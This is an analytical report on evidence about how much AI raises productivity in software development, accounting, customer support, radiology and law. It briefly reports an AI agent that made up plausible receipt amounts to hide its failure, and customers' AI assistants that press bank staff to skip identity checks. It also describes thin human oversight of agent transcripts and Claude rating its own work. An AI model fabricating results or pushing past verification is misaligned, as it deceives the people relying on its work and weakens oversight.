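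Timing tasks also became harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and couldn't say how long a task had taken them. Others abandoned tasks when the coin toss assigned them to work without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned that way. Agents therefore make it difficult to run controlled trials that measure how much they help.

Even a perfect record of the old tasks would not capture the whole gain, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguished three ways to measure a speed-up, based on the tasks a person did before AI, the tasks they do now, or the value of what they produce.

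The three speed-ups can differ widely. For example, a programmer might spend 30 hours a week fixing bugs and 10 hours writing tests. AI makes writing tests ten times as fast but doesn't help with the bugs. The old week's work now takes 31 hours, a speed-up of 1.3. But because tests are now quick to write, the programmer writes many more of them, and spends 25 hours on bugs and 15 on tests. Doing this new week's work without AI would take 175 hours, a speed-up of 4.4.

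The gain in value lies somewhere in between. The programmer could have used AI to do 1.3 times as much of the old mix of work and instead chose the new mix, so must have thought it better. But the extra tests can't be worth the 140 hours they would have taken by hand, or it would have been worth writing more of them before. People who report that AI makes them several times as fast may be thinking of how long the new week's work would have taken by hand. Their figure can then be correct and still much higher than the gain to their employer.

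Researchers can avoid the refusals by not asking anyone to work without AI. For its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

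Law professors at the University of Minnesota used a similar design in a trial published in April 2026. According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 students either worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start or used it only to edit their finished work. Designs like these can compare models or ways of working, but they don't measure the gain over working without AI.

### Help with one step or the whole task

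The 90% claim is about handing an entire task to AI, and there is little evidence on this from people at work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 office tasks, such as matching invoices, preparing slides about a stock and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, recorded their screens, and let them use any software. About a quarter of the 48 recordings showed someone using AI.

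Most of these people used AI for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo. They worked 24.3% faster than the people without AI, and 77% of their steps matched those of that group. The others gave AI the whole task. They were 17.7% slower, and their work changed from making things to reviewing and debugging what AI had made, so only 40% of their steps matched.

The 17.7% figure is fragile because it comes from only three people, a quarter of a quarter of the 48 freelancers. They chose to hand over the whole task, and Wang and colleagues note that people who did so tended to be less expert, so they might have been slower anyway. The change in what they did is more believable than the change in speed, because the recordings show it directly.

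On tasks that both completed, agents working alone took 88% less time than people. An open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on its model, while the freelancers charged $24.79 on average. But the agents succeeded much less often, and some hid their failures. One agent that couldn't read scanned receipts made up plausible amounts and entered them in the spreadsheet. Someone reviewing such a spreadsheet would see nothing wrong unless they opened the receipts.

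Wang and colleagues also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. The agent had failed at a data analysis because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the rest correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. This is a single demonstration, with agents from 2025. Amodei assumes that people keep the part that needs judgement, but in this case the person's part was collecting files.

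### Why the results differ

Among programmers, the results range from large gains to a loss. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and co-authors, which Becker and colleagues discuss, developers with an AI assistant were 56% faster at writing a basic web server. A model can learn from many similar programs online, and the developers needed no knowledge of an existing project. The METR developers worked in code they knew better than the model did. Most professional work probably lies between these extremes, and one worker's tasks vary within that range during a day.

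Motivation also affects the result. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) rewarded writers for originality or for technical quality. Those with AI took 18.6 minutes and those without it took 20.6, a saving of about 10%. The researchers suggest that people who cared about the result had to read, judge and revise what AI wrote instead of simply accepting it. Professionals whose names are on their work are probably more like these writers than like volunteers who want to finish.

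Less skilled people often gain more from AI, as the weakest law students and Figma's product managers did, and as new staff did in a study of customer support. The slow freelancers in Wang's study seem to contradict this. The difference may be that Figma's participants had a picture of the correct result and a moderator who confirmed that they had matched it, so they lacked only the skill to produce it, which AI supplied. The freelancers had to judge for themselves whether AI had done the task properly, which takes much of the expertise they lacked.

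Finally, studies differ in when they stop timing the work. Most trials on set tasks stop when the participant hands in the work, so they don't count the time graders spend reading it. METR's trial included the time developers spent making changes that a reviewer had asked for, but not the reviewer's own time. A firm has to pay for that checking. If an AI draft saves the writer 20 minutes but takes the manager 15 minutes longer to check, the firm saves five minutes, while a trial that times only the writer would record a saving of 20.

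## Company records from software development

Software companies can measure the work of both writers and reviewers, because their systems log who wrote each change to a program, who reviewed it and how long that took. Software engineering is also the profession where AI's share of the core task has come closest to 90%, so its records are the closest thing so far to a direct test of Amodei's remark.

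Developers usually submit code changes as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is *merged* into the main program. Companies like to count merged pull requests and lines of code because their systems record both automatically. Neither number measures how many hours people worked or what the code was worth.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic reported in its share sale prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution. Companies are liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the numbers are probably accurate by Anthropic's own definition. But Anthropic chose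 the measure and, because it sells Claude, had an incentive to choose a flattering one.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the lines of code that the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This counts only lines that the company's software can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's work, and ordinary programs generate some of the other lines, so people typed less than 20%. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A rise from eight times to over 45 times in a single quarter would be remarkable, and part of it may come from a broader definition of code. Anthropic's leaders had already quoted a share of 90% or more for Claude by including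 scripts and experimental code.

Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much of the old work it has taken over, because most of what it writes is code that nobody would have written before. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the 2024 volume, the other 20% was 1.6 times the 2024 volume. At 45 times the 2024 volume, a remaining 10% is 4.5 times the 2024 volume. Engineers surely don't type more code by hand than they did in 2024, so much of that remainder must be generated code or work by Claude that the company couldn't trace.

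In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed its research teams, and 130 employees estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

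The company's estimate for its research as a whole is lower still. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports from Anthropic's August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the merged code, but that the company doesn't yet believe its AI research moves twice as fast as it would without AI. Both estimates can be right under Amdahl's law. If people work four times as fast, but their work took less than two thirds of the original time, research as a whole speeds up less than twofold. Waiting for experiments to run could easily take the other third.

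Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much staff productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that making everyone's labour about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic's research close to double speed, which is a reason to doubt the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain.

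In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of who leads the work, which comes closer to the idea of automating a job. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

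In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Anthropic can also report that AI writes 90% of its code. Of these three measures, only the share of work that AI leads is close to what this report calls automation.

The 26% figure has an obvious weakness, because Claude both investigated the tasks and rated them. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, a second copy may well make the same mistake. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and that complaint still applies until the outside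 monitoring begins.

### What Anthropic's staff have left to do

Like Amodei, Anthropic describes the remaining human work as directing far more work than one person could before. Staff have also used Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years.

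People may not keep the job of choosing the direction, however. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher made a choice that sent the work off course. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. It chose the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

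Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had made mistakes in them, which favours the model. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Even so, an assistant that catches some of its user's bad decisions is already doing part of the work that the hopeful account leaves to people.

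### A company told to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest independent evidence. It studies a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are probably better than a typical firm's.

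The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company attributes to AI rose from almost none to about 90%. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached that level in the tenth month.

Not all of the increase can be attributed to AI, because other things changed at the company during those months. The early users had also been far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed.

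Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5, but the colleagues' growth suggests that it would have grown by a factor of 1.2 anyway. The estimated effect of AI is therefore a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

By this method, AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level at April 2026 levels of use. Developers gained about 12% when they started, and the rest came as they used AI more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. High productivity may also lead to heavy use, since people who write more code have more occasions to use AI.

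The true figure could be higher or lower than 1.46. The method attributes to AI only what users gained over non-users, so it leaves out improvements that reached everyone, such as those from AI reviewers. Some non-users also used AI. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. For these reasons, He and colleagues place AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5 and 2.09. But developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14–18%, which could be due to chance.

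These gains are all far below tenfold. If working hours stayed about the same, a gain of 1.46 to 2.09 times means the average pull request took 32% to 52% less of the developers' time, even though AI was writing nine in ten of them. That fits a job in which typing code took up only part of the week.

### Whether the extra work was real

Developers who have to double their pull request count can split each change in two, but the records contain little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers' active days per month rose from 14.1 to 15.2, and the share of their logged activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra lines are weaker evidence of extra work, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose.

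The gain was much larger in newer projects. In projects that the company had started since 2022, developers produced 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. In older projects the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. This resembles the result of METR's 2025 trial, in which developers who knew their large, old projects well worked more slowly with AI.

Managers gained most, with 86% more pull requests after adoption, against 27% for the most junior group. Many of the managers had written little code before. As with the product managers in Figma's experiment, AI let people do work that others had mostly done. The number of people submitting code also grew to about one and a half times its earlier level, since total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per active developer grew 2.09-fold. The figures don't separate new hires from existing staff who had started to code.

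Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI caused the whole doubling in pull requests, the increase comes to about $37 for each extra one. If AI raised them by a factor of 1.46, it comes to about $61. These amounts are small compared with a programmer's pay, but they leave out the time people spent reviewing the code.

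### What happened to review

The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, programs that read a pull request and comment on it. AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at first and about 84% by the end. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

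A smaller share of the remaining human review included written comments. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. The table shows these percentages as approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
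| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold | 2.1-fold |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 | 9-fold | – |

Reviewers therefore commented on about as many pull requests as before, around three a month for the median reviewer, while the amount of code they were responsible for doubled. Colleagues approved the extra changes without comment or did not look at them at all. Because pull requests were also longer, comments per line of code must have fallen even further.

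A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, or may be satisfied with what the AI reviewer already found. Reviewers may also have saved their comments for the changes that needed them, and there is some support for this in the data. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for their size, the ones with the AI label received about 9% more comments from people. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have looked harder at AI's code when they looked at it at all, unless the company tended to put the label on more difficult work.

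Delays show the same strain. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests that received a human comment took longer than about 63 hours from first edit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests also rose and then fell, but they fell mainly because the company sent fewer pull requests to a careful human reader. Late in the period, it began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

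Developers at this company apparently used the time they saved on typing code to start more changes, rather than to review more carefully as the hopeful account predicted, and each change got less of a colleague's attention. But the records don't show whether developers read an agent's code before submitting it. If they do, some of the attention has moved from the reviewer to the author. Otherwise, the code may reach customers without anyone having read it.

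Anthropic ran into the same limit. It says human review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers produce more code, and Claude now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a test on past code, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot site. Oversight of the agents themselves is even more selective. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and people read about 50 of them. Anthropic quotes one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

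### Whether quality suffered

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after their AI-written pull requests merged than after other pull requests. They were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin, because they were busier overall.

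This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slower decline. A flat revert rate on three times the volume means about three times as many reverts, and customers notice the number of faults more than the rate. Developers can also repair a fault with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of pull request, and the data don't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The records also don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to change in a few years.

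### Microsoft's command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers a much larger sample, tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI during the company's rollout in early 2026. People type instructions to these agents in a text window, and the agents then edit files and run programs by themselves.

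To estimate the effect, the researchers predicted how many pull requests engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January would have merged without the agents. They based the prediction on these engineers' output over the previous 15 months and the output of colleagues who never used the agents. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a likely range of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect. Engineers who chose to start in the first week may still have differed from the others in ways that the prediction missed.

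The 24% is the gain over earlier AI tools, because Microsoft's engineers had been using AI assistants in their code editors for several years, so it should be smaller than the gain over working without AI. The gain also lasted, with estimates of 29.4% for February and 20.0% for March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. In an earlier study, He and other co-authors found that the gain in open-source projects that adopted Cursor faded in the second month and disappeared by the third. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the contrast, and that the project averages may have fallen as less enthusiastic developers joined in.

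The engineers also merged more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents more. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, they merged 15% more when they used one on three days and 50% more when they used one on five or more. Engineers with more code to write in a given week would both use agents more and merge more, even if the agents didn't help, so the figures probably overstate the effect of heavier use. The authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they say this may have influenced their questions and interpretation.

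With a 24% gain, an engineer could have produced the same output as before and freed almost eight hours of a 40-hour week. But engineers merged more pull requests, so they put at least part of the gain into more code. Microsoft also asked people who had attended an internal training day on the agents what they did with the time they saved, and 609 answered. Some updated documentation or built small tools for their teams. Others made changes they would previously have avoided, such as splitting a huge test project into five files, or worked on several things at once.

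One senior developer's experience is an example of this last habit. A coding task often took five to ten rounds of clarification, and the agent needed 10 to 15 minutes for each. While waiting, the developer reviewed other people's code, read design documents or attended meetings. This is close to the hopeful account, since the developer spent the time on review and coordination while the agent wrote code, but it also meant returning to the same task many times in an afternoon.

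Murphy-Hill and colleagues present themes and quotations rather than counts, so the survey shows what some engineers did but not how common it was. People who attend a training day on agents are also more likely than most to be enthusiastic about them. None of the quoted engineers reports using the saved time to go home earlier.

### What merged code leaves out

A pull request that fixes a fault stopping customers from paying counts the same as one that changes the colour of a button. Doubling the number of pull requests therefore doubles their value only if the added ones are worth as much as the old ones, and there is good reason to expect them to be worth less. Redwood Research argued that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

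Suppose a team has a list of 40 possible changes. The best is worth 40 points to the company, the next 39, and so on down to 1. If the team has time for 20 changes a month, it picks the best 20, for a total of 610 points. If AI lets it make all 40, the total is 820. The team has doubled its pull requests but delivered only 34% more value. If each change also takes a colleague's time to review, or makes the program harder to maintain, the last few may do the company more harm than good.

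Activity on GitHub, the site where most of the world's developers store their code, shows a similar pattern. According to Anthropic, developers and their agents saved about one billion sets of changes there in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. It is very unlikely that people got 14 times as much use out of the world's new software.

The count can also miss value. AI may make a large and useful change possible that was previously too expensive to attempt, which would give the team in the example a better list to choose from. Developers also do work that never becomes a pull request, such as designing a system, talking to customers or training a new colleague. Sarkar's 2025 paper on Cursor's coding agent is titled *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, and developers should have more time for this higher kind of work if Amodei is right. A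 company that counts only merged code would see no benefit if its engineers spent the saved hours on a better design, and might even record a drop in output.

The value of code therefore depends on what it does. Anthropic's 800 fixes are better evidence of value than its 45-fold increase in code, because the company could count the errors before and after and see that almost all had gone. Even there, the engineer's estimate of four years measures the effort saved, and nobody had thought the work worth that much of a person's time.

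## Company records from accounting, customer support, medicine and law

A month's accounts, an answered complaint or a reported scan is a more uniform unit of work than a pull request, so records from other professions can show more clearly whether people use saved time to handle more cases or to handle each one better. In the records available so far, AI did much less of these jobs than of programming, and far less than 90%.

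### Accounting

Much of bookkeeping is deciding which account each payment belongs to, and software can now do most of this. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied what accountants do when software does most of the sorting. They surveyed 277 accountants in late 2024 and early 2025 and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. A company that sells AI accounting software supplied the transactions, and nearly all the accountants surveyed were its customers.

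Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who didn't. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, according to passages quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post. They spent more time talking to clients and checking quality, as the hopeful account predicts.

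The saved hours are far too few to explain the extra clients. An accountant who spends a freed 8.5% of the week on more clients, at the same standard, can take on about 9% more. To take on 55% more, AI users would also have to do the rest of their work about 1.4 times as fast. AI may explain some of that speedup, since Choi says it also helps with the preparation for each client. But Choi and Xie note that the firms in their data chose to use AI, and firms with many clients may have had more reason to. Only about 10% of the surveyed accountants used AI in their daily routine, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, so the users were probably unusual in other ways too.

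It's also unclear whether each client got more attention. If communication and quality checks rose from 20% of the week to 28.5%, they took 43% more time, but with 55% more clients, each client got about 8% less. With the same 8.5-point increase, each client would get more time only if these tasks used to take less than about 15% of the week.

The books themselves seem to have improved. Users finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and sorted transactions into 12% more accounts, for example by separating bonuses from other pay. The extra detail makes the books more useful but not necessarily more accurate. The best evidence on accuracy is a small pilot experiment in which participants who were randomly given AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

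Experienced accountants gained more from AI than juniors did. They used it more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which record costs and income in the month they belong to rather than when the money moves. The software shows a confidence level for each suggestion, and *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when that level was low, while juniors more often accepted the suggestion. At the time, AI had little effect on audit, tax strategy and valuation, which need the most judgement.

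### Customer support with an AI assistant

In customer support, by contrast, less skilled staff gained the most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support staff at a business software company while it introduced an assistant that suggests replies. The company gave people access at different times, so the researchers could compare staff who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

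With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30% more. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled staff gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new staff quit. The researchers had no data on wages or hiring, so they couldn't tell whether the company used the gain to handle more problems or to employ fewer people.

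Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial of a similar assistant among 5,940 first-year support staff at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, in early 2024. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to it cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted almost eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened chats by less than 8%.

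Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem as often as before. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's rules on what staff may offer an unhappy customer, which did not change during the trial. The bottleneck was finding an acceptable solution within those rules, which the assistant couldn't loosen.

Ratings rose by 0.81 points out of five for the fifth of staff who had scored lowest before the trial, and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth. Taobao's staff handle several chats at once, and there is weak evidence that top performers who used the assistant left customers waiting longer while they dealt with others. About half of their switches were to diagnose another customer's problem. This suggests that some of the best staff responded to faster diagnosis by switching between chats more, and that their customers rated them lower as a result.

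### Customer support when AI runs the chat

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that handled whole chats on its own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company's system picked out standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. For a random group of workers, the AI agent handled these chats while the worker supervised, taking over if monitoring software raised an alarm or the worker saw trouble coming. These workers handled all other chats themselves.

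The table compares the AI agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of AI agent's chats | Length of chat | Rating (out of 5) | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished it | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software passed it on because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
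| Software passed it on because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

A person had to intervene in 65% of the chats the company had judged suitable for AI, so the AI agent finished only about 2% of all chats by itself. When the AI agent passed on a problem that was too hard for it, the worker did as well as one who had handled the chat from the beginning, though the customer spent more time overall. The length of a chat includes the customer's time with the AI agent, so these figures don't show how much time the worker spent.

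Upset customers were much harder to win back. Workers replied to them more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. The software tended to notice anger late, and Wang and colleagues suspect that workers gave up on conversations that already seemed lost. Workers who stepped in before the software alerted them did better, perhaps because the customers were still fairly calm.

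The trial also gives unusually direct evidence for the focus effect. Workers whose AI agent took over whole chats switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves. Compared with the control group, those chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings were 0.09 points higher. The gains were small, but AI also took only a small share of the work. Alibaba's other trial tested an assistant that sped up part of every chat, which may have had the opposite effect by leading the best staff to handle more chats at once.

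A firm could instead have some workers supervise AI full time and others handle the remaining chats. Wang and colleagues expect specialised supervisors to notice anger sooner. These supervisors would also spend all day with frustrated customers, slowly lose touch with ordinary cases, and have no chats of their own to improve.

### The calls that still reach people

The Alibaba trial ran when AI handled very few chats. As chatbots handle more of them, the mix that reaches people changes. Suppose a team gets 60 simple chats of 5 minutes and 40 hard ones of 15 minutes. If AI handles all the simple ones, the average chat that reaches a person rises from 9 minutes to 15, even though nobody is working more slowly.

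The only figures on chat length during this shift come from Comm100, which sells customer-service chatbots. It found that the average chat handled by a person stayed at 8 minutes 50 seconds for two years running, and argues that staff got faster while their chats got harder. The average could also have stayed the same because neither happened. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, quotes a Deloitte consultant who describes teams handling "edge case after edge case after edge case", without the easy calls that used to give them a rest. It also cites a Gartner finding that 60% of workers do not want more complex tasks.

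Reports from South Korean call centres describe angrier customers. According to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, a trade union federation surveyed 168 call-centre workers in autumn 2025. They reported an average of 8.55 complaints a day before AI and 10.08 after it, a rise of 18%, and about 61% thought their conditions had got worse. The survey is small, relies on workers' memories and comes from a union with an interest in the result, but the rise is smaller than some workers' impressions. A bank employee interviewed in The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) estimated that customers now get irritated about three times as often.

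The same employee has a task that didn't exist a few months ago. Customers' AI assistants have started to phone the bank, about once a week at first and two or three times a day within two weeks. They ask for transactions that require verifying the customer's identity, offer to confirm it themselves, and keep arguing. She often ends up calling the customer. Customers' use of automation can therefore create more work for the people who serve them.

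### Radiology

Demand for radiologists, who interpret medical images, is at a record high, although AI researchers have long expected to replace them. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that an AI model from 2017 could already detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Slashdot's summary of the article, also titled *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

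One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes choosing the right scan for a patient, talking to other doctors, explaining results and teaching. Mousa estimates that reading takes 36% of radiologists' time, while a study that Watts describes puts it at about 67%, perhaps because they define reading differently. If AI read every image and nobody checked it, radiologists would get through their work at most 1.6 times as fast by the first estimate and 3 times as fast by the second, both far short of tenfold.

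Approved AI tools also do much less than read every image. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Some draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and others mark possible abnormalities. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a hospital other than the one they were trained in, and only 48% of radiologists use AI. Radiology is therefore weak evidence that a job can survive 90% automation, because AI does far less than 90% of the work.

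Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools that mark abnormalities can slow down radiologists, who have to check whether each mark is real. He told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a person would not. The radiologist therefore has to judge each of the AI's decisions in addition to reading the images.

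The number of scans has also kept growing. Issue Number One (2026), a site run by a New York journalism school, explains that older people need at least twice as much imaging as everyone else, and that emergency and primary care doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. This is not a Jevons effect, because cheaper reading didn't cause the growth, but it does mean that AI could save a lot of labour before hospitals need fewer radiologists. The study that Watts describes predicts 33% fewer hours within five years. If that prediction assumes a constant number of scans, a 50% rise in scans would cancel the reduction.

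Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to get through more scans, not to replace radiologists. The only source for this is MedScout, which sells market data. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace many radiologists, according to a critical opinion piece, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. Other leaders quoted there blame regulation, so the law may be keeping people on some image reading where their accuracy is no longer needed.

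Doctors still perform colonoscopies themselves, but AI software can mark possible polyps on the live video. An analysis of 43 trials found that doctors detect more polyps with this help. Autor puts the gain in randomised trials at 5 to 20 percentage points in the share of examinations that find a precancerous polyp. He also discusses a study of four Polish centres, where that share fell in examinations done without AI, from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and different patients may explain part of the drop. If AI use caused some of it, doctors in hospitals that rely on them to catch AI's mistakes may slowly become less able to do so.

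### Law

Legal document review means reading large sets of files to find those that matter to a case or a deal. Most of the files are irrelevant, so AI can select the few that seem to matter and a person can check them. That check won't catch relevant files that AI missed, so the firm also has to sample the files AI rejected.

The students in the legal trials described earlier had no clients to bill and no senior partner to report to. The trials therefore do not show whether partners, junior lawyers or cheaper contract staff would do the checking at a firm, or whether the client's bill would fall.

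How a law firm charges would affect how quickly it adopts AI. Suppose junior lawyers spend 100 hours on a review at $300 an hour, so the client pays $30,000. If AI does the first pass and checking takes 20 hours, a firm that bills by the hour earns $6,000. It would need five times as many reviews to earn as much as before, so it has little reason to adopt AI quickly. A firm that charges a fixed fee of $30,000 keeps the saving, at least until a competitor offers a lower price. Hourly billing could therefore slow automation even where it works, or encourage lawyers to check more thoroughly.

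### Where the time went, and who gained skill

The table sets out the four professions side by side, with the two kinds of customer-support AI in separate rows.

| Work | Where saved time went | Skill needed for the remaining work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | More clients, client contact and checks | More, to judge uncertain entries | Faster, more detailed books; accuracy tested only in a pilot |
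| Support, AI assistant | More problems solved per hour | Less for newcomers | Better for weaker staff, worse for the best |
| Support, AI agent | More attention to other chats | Probably more, for upset customers and unusual problems | Slightly better in people's own chats, worse in AI's |
| Radiology | Little saved so far | Probably more, to judge AI's findings | More polyps found in colonoscopy trials |
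| Law | Not measured | Not measured | Better work by students |

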